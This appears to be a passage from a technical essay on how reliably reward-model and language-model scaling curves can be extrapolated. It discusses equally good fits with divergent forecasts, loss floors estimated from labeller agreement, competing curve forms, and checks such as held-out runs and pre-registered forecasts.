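The two requirements differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A developer who followed the standard procedure would have seen only one curve and had no sign of the others.

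Part of this range comes from poor searching for the best fit. The standard fits had a misfit 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, so other curves could fit just as well or better. Using more starting points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On Meta's Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The researchers found the extreme curves by local search, which can miss more extreme ones, so the true ranges are at least as wide as those reported.

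Better searching doesn't remove the problem. In a synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten points with 2% noise and fitted a law with three constants. Two fits, both within 1% of the lowest possible misfit, gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the measured range. They call this the Rashomon effect, a statistical term for very different models that fit the same data about equally well. They designed the example to produce the effect, so 74.6 isn't typical. But ten points is realistic for a reward model study, and far fewer than in the four published sets.

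To prove that a fit is within 1% of the best possible, they rewrote the law so that raising any constant raises every prediction for the measured runs. The algorithm works on boxes, each of which sets a range for every constant. Within a box, the lowest values of the constants give the lowest predictions and the highest values give the highest. If a measured loss lies outside that interval, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. The algorithm adds up these minimum errors for each box, discards boxes that can't beat the best fit found so far, and splits the rest into smaller ones. A similar search finds the highest and lowest predictions among the near-best fits. For a law with three constants, each search took under a minute. With five constants and a tight tolerance, the search needed more compute than they had allotted, so they used local search on the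 published sets.

In the synthetic example, the near-best fits predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at the larger scale. The true curve, which generated the data, gives about 0.045 there. The whole range is too high because the true curve has a bend and no floor, and the fitted law, which has no bend, can only approximate it with a floor. Even a proven range of fits can therefore miss the true value if the formula is wrong.

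A tolerance of 1% is also much stricter than the noise justifies. For a least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, an ordinary 95% confidence region would include fits with nearly three times the minimum squared error. Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge that they treat the measured losses as fixed, although each comes from a single training run and would have differed with another seed.

### The irreducible loss

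In long extrapolations, most of the disagreement comes from the irreducible loss, as Lourie and colleagues found with small language models. An error in the floor also distorts the exponent, as Zhao warns. Take a reward model with a test loss of 0.62 at 5,000 comparisons and 0.56 at 80,000. Both of these curves pass through the two points:

| Floor | Exponent | Loss at 20,000 | Loss at 8 million | Comparisons needed for a loss of 0.51 |
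|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.588 | 0.493 | 2 million |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.585 | 0.519 | 104 million |

With the higher floor, there is less loss left to remove, so the curve has to approach the floor faster to match the same two measurements. At 20,000 comparisons the curves differ by 0.003, which would be hard to detect with a few thousand test pairs. Yet the amount of data needed to reach a loss of 0.51 differs 53-fold between them. This ratio is large because the curves are nearly flat there, and at 8 million comparisons their losses differ by only 0.026.

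Disagreement between labellers gives reward model teams some information about the loss floor, because the floor comes partly from that disagreement. If two labellers from the same pool agree on 72% of pairs, as Stiennon's did, a perfect predictor would have an average loss between 0.39 and 0.45. The upper figure applies if labellers are equally likely to disagree on every pair, and the lower one if they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A fitted curve with a floor of 0.2 would therefore be wrong, however well it matched the runs.

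A single model's learning curve levels off at the irreducible loss plus whatever the model's limited size adds, so agreement doesn't give an upper limit for that level. A floor of 0.50 could be right for a small network. These figures also don't apply to clean labels from a gold reward model.

A team that compares two labelling methods on the same test set could also fit both curves with one shared floor. This removes a common source of false crossings, but it assumes that models trained with either method would eventually learn the same thing. The flat *WorldPM* curves on subjective tests suggest that this assumption can fail when the training labels come from a different group of people.

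### Extending a preference-data curve to 30 million comparisons

The choice between √log M and log M is a problem of form, since each has a single best fit. Suppose that both curves match exactly at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range that Aouad and colleagues measured, and call the gain between those points 1. The table adds a power law with a ceiling and an exponent of 0.1:

| Curve | 600 | 10,300 | 300,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
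|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log M | 0 | 0.458 | 1 | 1.371 | 1.741 |
| √log M | 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 1.304 | 1.585 |
| Power law with a ceiling | 0 | 0.535 | 1 | 1.239 | 1.428 |

At 30 million comparisons, log M predicts a further gain of 0.741 times the gain already seen, √log M predicts 0.585 times, and the power law predicts 0.428 times. Under the power law, the total gain can never exceed 2.16 times the gain already seen. If √log M is right, it would take about 115 million comparisons to reach the level that log M predicts for 30 million.

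Within the measured range, the √log M and log M curves differ most at about 10,300 comparisons, where the gap is 4.2% of the total gain. Ten runs spaced like those of Aouad and colleagues can separate the curves by two standard errors, when both constants are fitted, only if the standard error of every point is at most 2.4% of the gain. For an 80% chance of telling the curves apart, the standard error must be no more than about 1.7% of the gain.

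The published fits were not that precise. For the smallest proxy, the R² values imply that the points scattered around the best √log M curve by about 3% of the gain with clean labels and 8% with noisy ones. If the larger figure is random variation between runs, averaging it down to 2.4% would take about a dozen runs at every dataset size. Given this scatter, it is unsurprising that the test of √log M against log M gave no evidence either way for this proxy with clean labels and best-of-N (adjusted p = 1.000). The same test favoured √log M for the larger proxies.

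A larger dataset would distinguish the curves better than many repeated runs, because at 3 million comparisons the curves differ by 6.7% of the original gain, more than they do anywhere in the measured range.

### A straight line through three model sizes

Chen and colleagues extrapolated from even fewer points. They plotted the percentage improvement from their training over the original model for RM-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The three points lay approximately on a line, so they fitted a linear regression and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters. They concluded that the results "strongly support a scaling law".

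Three points are very weak evidence of a linear trend. Three random numbers from a normal distribution, plotted against any three sizes, give an R² above 0.95 about one time in seven. The percentage improvement in accuracy also can't keep rising indefinitely. A model that starts at 80% accuracy can achieve a relative improvement of at most 25%, and larger models usually start higher.

The final accuracies of the same models, 73.9%, 77.8% and 81.2%, show how much the form matters. Three simple curves fitted to them give:

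| Curve | R² | 3 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in parameters | 0.92 | 73.7% | 92.4% |
| Straight line in log parameters | 0.99 | 70.1% | 85.3% |
| Power law with a ceiling | 1.00 | 67.3% | 83.6% |

The power law fits perfectly because it has three constants and there are only three points, so its R² is not evidence that the power law is right. The line in log parameters has two constants, which leaves one degree of freedom. It predicts 85.3% at 72 billion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval of about 74% to 96%, which includes results worse than the 14-billion-parameter model's.

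RM-R1's second series, built from models already trained to reason, doesn't follow a line. It gains 10.4 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters but only 1.9 from 14 to 32 billion. Gains also slow in *CodeScaler* (2026), where reward models for computer code with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters score 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench. A line in log parameters through the two smaller models predicts 86.1% for the largest, about 2 points too high. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found consistent gains from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models did better in all of these families, but none has enough sizes to establish the shape of the curve.

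### Checking a forecast

The *CodeScaler* calculation is a small example of holding out the largest run, which means fitting the curve to the smaller runs and comparing its prediction for the largest with the measured result. Zhao recommends this because a formula should predict well at the scale where the decision will be made. The comparison shows when a formula bends the wrong way or a few small runs dominate the fit. For the preference data, if √log M and log M were each fitted to runs of up to 30,000 comparisons, their predictions at 300,000 would differ by about 6% of the total gain. But this tests only a tenfold increase, so an accurate prediction doesn't establish that the curve holds for another hundredfold. A team that tries ten formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out run has used that run to choose the formula, so it needs a new run to test it.

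Stating the forecast before the large run starts prevents that kind of selection. Gao and colleagues passed such a test by fixing their formula at 1,000 samples and applying it up to 60,000. Marin passed one on a larger scale. According to the model page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter language model, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. But the Delphi runs are one of the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits with very different extrapolations, so the smaller runs alone hadn't ruled out other forecasts. One success can't show how often such forecasts fail, especially if teams publish mainly the ones that worked. The test is also harder to pass by luck if the team states a range in advance and says what result would count as a failure.

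To produce that range, a team can refit the curve many times with different seeds, with one run left out, and with every reasonable form. This shows when the data don't determine the answer. But a range from one form can exclude the true value entirely, as the synthetic example shows, and even a range from several forms doesn't account for forms that nobody tried.

Residuals can suggest such a shape. If the points in the middle lie above the fitted curve and those at both ends lie below it, the curve bends too little. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a pattern of this kind in the standard law for model size and data, which adds a separate term for each. Its errors were small in the middle of their grids and grew towards the corners, where a large model had little data or a small one had a lot. They replaced the sum with

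L = E + (A·P^(−a) + B·D^(−b))^k,

where P is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. With k = 1 this is the old law. Any other k lets the benefit of more data depend on model size.

On a grid of 134 language models, the old law had an R² of 0.992 and an average error of 0.81% on held-out runs within the fitted range. On three much larger runs, its error was 5.17%, compared with 0.70% for the new law, so the high R² had not revealed how poorly the old law extrapolated. On a second grid, however, the errors on the largest runs were 2.46% for the old law and 2.31% for the new one, so correcting the residuals doesn't guarantee a much better forecast.

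Residuals are harder to read in a typical reward model study, because a pattern among ten points can easily arise by chance. If the points are checkpoints from one run, or come from nested datasets, neighbouring errors also tend to have the same sign, which can look like a bend in the curve.

The last precaution is to extrapolate less far. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in the exponent makes the forecast less certain as the logarithm of the distance grows. For a straight line fitted to ten runs evenly spaced in log M from 600 to 300,000, the standard error of the prediction at M = 300,000 is 0.59 times that of a single run. It rises to 0.92 times at 3 million and 1.27 times at 30 million. If each run has an error of 3% of the gain, the sampling error at 30 million is under 4%. The log M and √log M forms differ by 16% there, so the choice of form matters far more than noise in the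 runs.

The accuracy of an extrapolation depends as much on the range of the measured runs as on the target. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an interactive page about further training of the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from a fit. Removing them makes the predictions for held-out runs worse, and removing more makes the fit fail. Even a short extrapolation can miss a sudden change just beyond the data, like the drop in *WorldPM*'s training loss at 12.6 million comparisons.

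A team considering 30 million comparisons can buy 3 million first. The three curves for preference data predict a total gain of 1.24, 1.30 or 1.37 at 3 million, so by measuring the gain to within about 0.02, the team could see which fits best. It could then refit and extrapolate tenfold instead of a hundredfold when deciding about the rest.
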